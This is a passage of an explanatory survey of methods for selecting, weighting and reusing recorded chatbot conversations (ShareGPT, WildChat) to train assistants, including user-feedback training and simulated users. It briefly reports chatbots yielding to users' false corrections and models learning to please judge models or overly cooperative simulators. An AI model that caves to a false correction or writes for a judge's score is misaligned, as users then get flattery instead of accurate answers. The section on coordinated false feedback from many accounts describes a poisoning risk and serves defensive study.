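1. ChatGPT rewrites a sample of instructions several times, making them more demanding at each step. It then scores all the versions of an instruction side by side, which brings out small differences.
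2. The researchers train a LLaMA model to predict these complexity scores. They train another in the same way to score the quality of answers.
3. For every round of a conversation, a program multiplies the complexity score by the quality score. It adds up the results to get a total for the conversation.
4. Starting with the highest total, the program adds conversations to the training set, but skips any that are too similar to one it has already chosen. It stops when the set reaches the planned size.

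Models trained on 6,000 examples that DEITA selected from a pool including ShareGPT matched or beat chatbots trained on more than ten times as much data. DEITA favours long conversations because it multiplies the complexity and quality scores for each round, then adds the results. Ten rounds that score 3 on both measures total 90, compared with 50 for two rounds that score 5 on both. The method also depends on how ChatGPT rates answers.

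A much simpler method is to take the longest answers. For *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024), Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained models on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 preferred these models' replies to those of models trained on LIMA's examples or on examples that ChatGPT had rated highly. Model judges prefer longer replies, so this method may partly select for what they score highly.

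### When random selection does as well

A complex method for selecting training examples is worth using only if it beats a random sample of the same size. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) compares methods that choose up to 2.5 million examples from a pool of almost 6 million. Many earlier methods did worse than random selection, and their results got worse as the pool grew.

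The main exception was RDS+, which compares examples by their embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text. The developer supplies some samples of the task the model should learn, and RDS+ picks the training examples whose embeddings are closest to those of the samples. It outperformed every other method at all the sizes tested. Using a smaller model to compute the embeddings takes less computation but gives somewhat worse results.

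Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, using WildChat and another collection of about a million examples. They tested methods in which a model scores the data without help from a stronger model, and almost none clearly beat random selection. Variety in the data mattered more than high scores for individual examples. Choosing long examples takes little compute and worked fairly reliably, especially with weaker base models.

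A likely reason is that a random sample keeps the variety of the whole pool. A scoring program that takes only the top 1 percent may pick thousands of similar examples, or unusual ones that it scores too highly. Larger pools contain more of these examples. ShareGPT is much smaller than the pools in these studies, so scoring may work better on it. Developers who score their conversations should still train a model on a random sample before trusting the scores.

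### OpenChat: weighting by teacher

Deleting a conversation gives it a weight of zero, but a developer can also keep it and let it count for less. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *OpenChat*, did this with about 70,000 ShareGPT conversations. GPT-4 had answered about 6,000 of them and GPT-3.5 the other 64,000. The researchers had no ratings of individual answers, so they used the teacher's name as a rough reward r, with 1 for GPT-4 and a smaller number for GPT-3.5. Their training objective is to maximise

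J = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ, π_c)

Here x is the user's request, y is an answer, and π_θ is the model being trained. The reference π_c is the distribution of answers in the data for a given teacher c. The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that difference. The model should favour answers with a high reward while staying close to the conversations it learns from. In most reinforcement learning of this kind, the reference is the model before training. The researchers used the conversations instead because even GPT-3.5's answers were probably better than the base model's.

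The best solution has a simple form:

π*(y | x, c) ∝ π_c(y | x, c) · exp(r / β)

A developer can approach it with ordinary supervised fine-tuning by multiplying each conversation's loss by exp(r/β). The researchers set this weight to 1 for GPT-4 conversations and 0.1 for GPT-3.5 conversations. If all conversations were equally long, those from GPT-4 would make up 9 percent of the data but 48 percent of the total weight.

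The chat template also identifies the teacher model by including "GPT4" in the speakers' labels for GPT-4's conversations and "GPT3" for the others. The model can then learn two ways of answering without mixing them. When people use the model, the labels always include "GPT4".

Wang, Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B with and without each part. GPT-4-based judges compared each model's answers with those of text-davinci-003 on AlpacaEval and GPT-3.5 on the other two tests, and the table gives the win rates in percent. The last test uses the 80 questions from the original Vicuna evaluation.

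| Training | Conversations | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Vicuna questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat | 70,000 | 89.5 | 57.5 | 85.0 |
| Without weights | 70,000 | 89.1 | 52.8 | 80.0 |
| Without labels | 70,000 | 79.1 | 38.1 | 64.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70,000 | 78.6 | 33.1 | 46.3 |
| Ordinary, GPT-4 only | 6,000 | 85.8 | 33.4 | 84.4 |
| Ordinary, GPT-3.5 only | 64,000 | 76.5 | 16.9 | 35.0 |

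The labels helped much more than the weights, and the formula suggests why. For a given teacher, every answer has the same reward, so exp(r/β) is the same for all of them and cancels out when the probabilities are made to add up to 1. A model that could fit both teachers' answers perfectly would end up the same with or without the weights. The weights matter only because a real model has limited capacity and training time, and they direct more of both to GPT-4's answers.

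With ordinary fine-tuning, the 6,000 GPT-4 conversations gave better results than the full 70,000 on AlpacaEval and the Vicuna questions, and about equal results on MT-Bench. The score of 84.4 may be a misprint. The paper gives this row an average of 64.5, but its three scores average 67.9, and replacing 84.4 with 74.4 would correct the average. Even then, the advantage on the Vicuna questions would be large. These results support the idea that the Vicuna team's small set did well partly because GPT-4 had written all its answers.

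GPT-4 may favour models that imitate it, so a test with fixed answers is a useful check. On the English tasks in AGIEval, a collection of exam questions written for people, OpenChat was the only fine-tuned 13B model in the comparison with a higher average than the Llama 2 base model. OpenChat's weighting is still crude, because a careless answer from GPT-4 counts ten times as much as an excellent one from GPT-3.5. The researchers suggest rating each conversation separately.

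### ReSURE: weighting by loss

ReSURE, which Du and colleagues published in August 2025, sets a weight for each conversation during training. It treats a conversation as unreliable if the model's loss on it is unusually high. Later turns tend to be harder to predict, so the program compares a conversation only with others that have the same number of turns. For each such group, it keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the loss, and sets a threshold:

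τ = μ + σ

A conversation with a loss ℓ below the threshold keeps its full weight. Above it, the weight falls:

w = exp(−(ℓ − τ) / τ)

If the mean loss for three-turn conversations is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.3, the threshold is 1.3. A conversation with a loss of 1.95 then gets a weight of 0.61, and one with a loss of 2.6 gets 0.37. A minimum weight, recalculated for each batch, ensures that no conversation is ignored completely. Unreliable conversations don't affect the running mean, so a series of bad ones can't raise the threshold. The weight applies to the whole conversation, so one very poor answer can reduce the influence of several good ones.

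A good answer may have a high loss because it concerns an obscure subject or is in a less common language, while a fluent answer with a false date may have a low loss. The method is therefore better at finding text that is unlike the rest than at finding mistakes. That may still be useful, since training for a long time on facts that are new to a model can make it less accurate.

ReSURE also outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on ShareGPT in two tests besides the original MT-Bench. On new ShareGPT conversations, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 6.55 before the extra training, 6.09 after ordinary fine-tuning and 6.95 with ReSURE. On an extended version of MT-Bench with longer conversations, the scores were 6.64, 5.80 and 6.83. However, Du and colleagues' results may not carry over to base models.

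The weights may not be the main reason for this improvement. When Du and colleagues switched them off while training on ChatAlpaca, a set of conversations generated with ChatGPT, the MT-Bench score fell only from 7.29 to 7.19. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data gave 6.97, so more than two-thirds of ReSURE's advantage remained without the weights. On the extended MT-Bench, more than nine-tenths remained. Something else in the procedure must have helped, perhaps the 640 high-quality conversations used at the start of training to set the first thresholds.

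Combining weighting with deletion worked better than either alone. The researchers used a reward model to remove the lowest-scoring quarter of the conversations before training. This raised the MT-Bench score from 6.97 to 7.15 with ordinary fine-tuning and from 7.29 to 7.58 with ReSURE. The gains were larger on the extended version, where scores rose from 5.99 to 6.68 with ordinary fine-tuning and from 6.76 to 7.35 with ReSURE.

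## Training on what users say

A model trained on recorded answers learns to imitate the chatbots that wrote them, and ChatGPT's answers from 2023 are now poor examples. The users' messages can stay useful for longer. Developers can have a newer model answer old requests, treat users' next messages as feedback on the previous answers, or train a model to write the user's side of conversations.

### New answers to old requests

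The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its models, so outsiders can see how it uses conversations. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes a recipe for turning Meta's Llama 3.1 into an assistant, and *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a later one for the institute's own base models. Both use requests from WildChat, whose users had agreed to publication, at several stages:

| Training stage | WildChat requests | Who wrote the answers |
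|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, fine-tuning | 100,000 | GPT-4, in the original conversations |
| Tülu 3, preference training | 100,000 | Tülu 3 and other models |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, fine-tuning | 302,406 | GPT-4.1, in place of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, preference training | 30,248 | Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-0.6B and other models |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, reinforcement learning | 18,761 | The model in training |
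| Olmo 3 Think, fine-tuning | 83,054 (7B) or 76,209 (32B) | DeepSeek R1 |
| Olmo 3 Think, preference training | 40,701 | Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B |
| Olmo 3 Think, reinforcement learning | 7,129 | The model in training |

In preference training, the model gets two answers to the same request and learns to make the better one more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. For general chat, a judge model scores these answers from 0 to 1.

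Tülu 3's developers kept existing answers written by a person or a leading model, so GPT-4's original answers stayed in the fine-tuning data. A year later, Olmo 3's developers no longer considered GPT-4 good enough and replaced its answers. Tülu 3's developers left out ShareGPT because its users had not consented, and they also removed the ShareGPT portion of another data set.

WildChat supplied 11 percent of Tülu 3's fine-tuning examples. When the developers left it out, the 8B model's average over twelve tests fell from 60.1 to 58.9. This 1.2-point drop is small, but repeating the full training with different random seeds had moved the average by only 0.3 points. The AlpacaEval score fell most, from 12.4 to 7.5, while the safety score rose by 2 points. Olmo 3's developers instead added WildChat to a basic mixture, and the AlpacaEval score rose from 5.8 to 19.2. That rise accounts for almost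 nine-tenths of the gain in the average over eight tests.

As with ShareGPT, the benefit appeared mainly when a model judged the answers. Neither experiment compared the WildChat requests with invented ones answered by the same model, so it's unclear whether the requests had to come from real users.

Olmo 3's developers also pruned the requests, removing or reducing bare greetings and requests for images, which the model can't produce. In a draft set of 57,819 chat examples for reinforcement learning, they found more than 900 appearances each of Natsuki, Monika, Sayori and Yuri, the four heroines of the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club*. They then limited each fictional character to ten examples. For preference training, they limited WildChat to 35 percent of the requests, explaining in a footnote that anyone who read WildChat prompts for a month would do the same.

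A newer model's answers aren't always worth copying either. Olmo 3 reports that fine-tuning an already well-trained 7B model on answers from Qwen3-32B lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5. Pairing the same answers with much worse ones from Qwen3-0.6B and using the pairs for preference training raised the score to 72.9. The 7B model had little left to gain from imitating Qwen3-32B, but it could still learn from the difference between a good answer and a bad one.

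Researchers were still using this data in 2026. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses Olmo 3's fine-tuning and preference data, including the same numbers of WildChat requests. *WildTrace* (October 2026) trains the 7B base model on the Instruct data.

### How a complaint becomes a training example

When the user reports that the holiday-photo program crashes on pictures from an old camera, the message shows roughly what was wrong with the first answer. Vicuna's training used such messages only as context for the next answer.

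Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort WildChat's user messages to see how common such feedback is. Opening requests made up 27 percent of the messages and new requests 40 percent. In another 27 percent, users retried a request and added feedback. They repeated a request without adding anything in 5 percent, and expressed satisfaction in only 1 percent. After the fifth turn, 83 percent of the messages contained feedback.

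The feedback category is broad because it includes users who add a detail they forgot. Many follow-up messages have nothing to do with the previous answer. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that a model could answer 36 percent of follow-up messages without seeing any earlier part of the conversation. A developer therefore has to separate the feedback from the other messages before using it.

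In Jin and colleagues' first method, user-guided rewrites, the model revises its earlier answer using the user's feedback. In the photo program example, the revised first answer would already handle the old camera's files. The revision and the original form a preference pair, with the revision marked as better.

The researchers also had a language model summarise each user's past conversations in a short description, which they call a persona. It might record that someone likes statistics or wants brief answers. The model then learns from the pairs by direct preference optimisation, which maximises

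J = E[log σ(β(log π(y⁺|x,p)/π_ref(y⁺|x,p) − log π(y⁻|x,p)/π_ref(y⁻|x,p)))]

Here x is the conversation so far, p is the persona, y⁺ is the revision, and y⁻ is the original answer, which stays in the training data as an example of what to avoid. π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before training, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how strongly the preference affects training. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the value of σ is 0.5. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the revision by 10 and lowers that of the original by 10, the value of σ rises to 0.88.

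### How a user's history shapes the reward

Most requests get no feedback, so Jin and colleagues' second method, user-based rewards, works without it. The model generates 64 answers to a request, and a reward model scores each one, taking the user's persona into account. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the preference pair. If a user likes statistics, an answer that includes them should score higher than an equally good one that doesn't.

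The personas suggest that users differ a good deal in the answers they prefer. Among 5,000 WildChat users, 60 percent seemed to prefer expert-level answers and 24 percent beginner-level ones. Half seemed to want full answers and 36 percent short ones. A language model inferred these preferences, and nobody asked the users.

Jin and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on later conversations by 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 compared each new answer with ChatGPT's original one. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won:

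| Training | Fit to the user | Following the request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Meta's own | 38.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 |
| New answers written without the feedback | 52.5 | 41.3 | 46.3 |
| Rewards that ignore the user | 52.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 |
| User-guided rewrites | 54.6 | 45.5 | 52.0 |
| User-based rewards | 61.0 | 46.8 | 51.3 |

About 70 percent of the overall gain came from writing new answers without the users' feedback, which raised the score by 13.8 points. Using the feedback added another 5.7. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the feedback made almost no difference (35.2 compared with 34.7, corrected for length).

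The 8B model had a corrected AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4 Turbo of 77.9 percent when trained with user-based rewards and 77.0 percent when trained with rewards not based on the user. Both rates are surprisingly high for a model of this size, especially with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Both versions had learned from the answers that a reward model scored highest out of 64, so they had probably also learned to write answers that such judges rate highly.

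Ten participants each judged 50 answers, and they also preferred the two methods' answers to those of the original Llama, 73 and 74 percent of the time. But they hadn't written the requests, so they could only guess what the actual users wanted.

Some of the users' complaints may also not match the faults in the answers used for training. The users were reacting to ChatGPT, but to avoid training on OpenAI's output, the researchers kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new answers to fit around them. A company that trains on its own chatbot's logs wouldn't have this problem, though it would need to deal with the privacy of users' histories.

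For mathematics, the researchers simulated user feedback. They took 10,000 wrong solutions in which people had already marked the errors, and added a message that pointed to the faulty step without correcting it. Training on the revised solutions raised the average on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8 percent. The simulated feedback was nearly always right, unlike feedback from real users.

### Mistaken and malicious feedback

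Jin and colleagues discarded any revision that the reward model scored below the original answer, then removed pairs of low overall quality. With these filters, rewriting improved results by 23.4 points on the WildChat test and 17.7 points on standard tests, compared with only 2.5 and 3.3 points without them.

The reward model therefore strongly affects what the student learns from users. Suppose a chatbot correctly names Dodoma as the capital of Tanzania, and the user insists that it is Dar es Salaam. The chatbot may then change its answer to match. The filter removes the new answer only if the reward model gives it a low score, either for the mistake or for another reason. If many such pairs get through, the student may learn to give in to users as well as learning false facts. The filter can also discard a user's valid correction because the reward model hasn't learned the fact.

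A malicious user could exploit this by submitting the same false correction from many accounts. Jin and colleagues mention harmful feedback and attempts to get around a model's restrictions, but their main experiments don't include a deliberate attack. Limiting how much any one person contributes is a sensible precaution. It may also help training, since data from 1,268 users gave better results than the same amount from ten. Feedback that a program can check is safer still. For example, a developer can run the photo program on an old camera's files to find out whether the complaint was justified.

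### Training a model to play the user

Developers often test assistants by having another chatbot play the user. That chatbot tends to state its request clearly and completely, which real users often don't do. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model called UserLM to write more like a real user.

The UserLM researchers began with WildChat's 478,498 English conversations and removed near-duplicates, which left 384,336. GPT-4o summarised what each user wanted in general terms. The researchers then trained UserLM to write the user's next message from this summary and the conversation so far, the reverse of Vicuna's loss masking, and to produce a special token when the user would stop. A conversation with three user messages gave four training examples, one for each message and one for the ending. The researchers kept all of a user's conversations in the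 same part of the data, so they could test the model on users who weren't in the training data.

UserLM comes in 1B and 8B sizes, both fine-tuned from Llama base models. Starting from versions that Meta had already trained as assistants gave worse results. On user messages from PRISM, a separate collection, perplexity was 27.3 for an 8B model that started as an assistant, and between 7.4 and 14.9 for the one that started as a base model, depending on whether it saw the summary. The researchers suggest that assistant training, much of it on synthetic text, moves a model away from the way people write, while a base model can still be trained for either role.

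GPT-4o was poor at playing the user. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked for the answer. GPT-4o dropped the user role and tried to answer in 61 percent of these conversations, while UserLM-8b did so in 6 percent. GPT-4o also rarely ended a conversation. A program for detecting AI-written text rated its opening messages as 3 percent likely to be human-written, compared with 80 percent for UserLM's and 90 percent for real users'.

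The choice of simulated user changed how capable the assistant seemed. Naous and colleagues ran 650 conversations in which GPT-4o, as the assistant, had to solve a school mathematics problem or write a short program. It succeeded 74.6 percent of the time when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4 percent of the time when UserLM did.

Some of this drop may come from flaws in the simulation. UserLM left out more of the necessary information than GPT-4o did, and in 44 percent of conversations it added demands that were not part of the task. Real users do both, but perhaps less often. The researchers did not give the same tasks to people, so the success rate with real users could lie between the two figures or outside them.

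*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of simulating users against about 1,000 real conversations. Chatbots told to act as users gave far more praise than real people, revealed more about themselves and wrote two to fourteen times as much. UserLM came closest overall, though many of the real conversations came from WildChat, the source of its training data. It wrote 90 words per conversation, compared with 150 for real users, and used a much narrower vocabulary. In conversations about job applications, real applicants mentioned former clients and colleagues, but UserLM did not.

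### Whether simulated users make better assistants

A realistic simulator could also help train assistants, because it can hold thousands of practice conversations without human users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* tested this in May 2026. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train copies of a 3B Qwen assistant, each with a different simulated user but otherwise in the same way. Two model judges scored each practice conversation.

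The trained assistants then competed with the original one on WildBench, a set of difficult WildChat tasks that the researchers kept out of training, and in live conversations with people:

| Simulated user in training | Wins on WildBench (percent) | Wins with people (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 14B chatbot told to act as a user | 55.4 | 50.6 |
| The same chatbot with varied personas | 61.3 | – |
| 14B model fine-tuned on WildChat users | 68.4 | 58.1 |
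| 32B model fine-tuned on WildChat users | 75.0 | – |

In the live test, 283 people worked on a piece of writing for at least five turns and chose between two assistants' answers at each turn. They saw no overall difference between the original assistant and the one trained against a role-playing chatbot. The trained assistant had scored much higher during practice, apparently because it had learned to satisfy an unusually cooperative chatbot.

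Training against the WildChat simulator produced a moderate but real improvement, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The gains on WildBench were largest in creative writing, role play and editing. The two approaches did about equally well on mathematics and programming, where success depends more on solving the problem than on dealing with the user. Using a larger model improved the WildChat simulator but not the role-playing one, probably because a stronger chatbot writes better prose without becoming more like a user.

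These results come from a small assistant, and the live test covered only writing. The WildChat simulator also had an advantage on WildBench, whose tasks come from WildChat too. The live test doesn't have this weakness, and it is the best evidence so far that recordings of real users can improve an assistant without copying the recorded answers.

### Donating conversations through ShareLM

These uses require recent conversations from people who have agreed to share them. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes a browser extension that collects them. Like ShareGPT, the extension reads chats from the web page, but it works with several chatbots and sends the conversations to an open research collection.

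Users first accept terms explaining that their conversations will become public. The extension then records every chat on the supported sites, and a banner shows that it is recording and has a button to pause it. Conversations stay on the user's computer for 24 hours, during which the user can read, rate or delete them. The extension then uploads the rest, and a program on the server removes names, addresses and phone numbers. Users can ask for conversations to be deleted later, though the developers warn that others may already have downloaded a copy.

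This is much clearer consent than ShareGPT obtained. It should also produce a more ordinary mix of conversations, because users don't have to decide that a chat is worth showing to someone. But they still choose what to delete, and people who install such an extension are not typical users.

The ShareLM collection held more than 2.3 million conversations in 2024, but most came from existing data sets such as WildChat and Chatbot Arena. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledged that the extension had few users. By their count, ShareGPT had gathered more than 400,000 conversations before it closed. ShareGPT users got a link they could send to friends, while ShareLM's contributors get little in return beyond having helped research.

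### Whether requests from 2023 and 2024 are still typical

Most of this research uses a version of WildChat that ends in spring 2024, and Liu and colleagues warn that it may not represent how people use chatbots now. The topics have probably shifted, since OpenAI's records show that a growing share of use is unrelated to work.

The clearest gap in old chat logs is tool use. WildChat's chatbots could only reply in text, whereas current assistants also search the web and operate other software. Olmo 3's developers had to add 227,579 examples of tool use to the Instruct data. In about 200,000 of them, language models made up the user's requests and the tools' responses, and also wrote the assistant's messages.

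The way people phrase requests may change more slowly. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 7,955 WildChat users and separated the wording of their requests from the task. Most people settled on a few phrasings within a handful of sessions and then reused them for many tasks. But when users switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to experiment again. Someone who started with ChatGPT in 2023 may therefore still have some old habits, though the several generations of models released since then may have led them to change others. Users who started later formed their habits with different chatbots.

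A result from the 2026 simulator study suggests that the older conversations are still useful. The researchers built a second simulator from WildChat conversations with other models, all later than the first set. With this simulator, the assistant trained against simulated 2023–2024 users scored 82.8 out of 100, compared with 61.1 for the original assistant and 76.8 for the best one trained against a role-playing chatbot. However, the later conversations end in July 2025, and the scores come from the same judges that guided the training. The old requests are probably still a reasonable starting point for everyday help with writing and questions, but a developer who wants to know what people ask assistants in 2026 needs newer ones.
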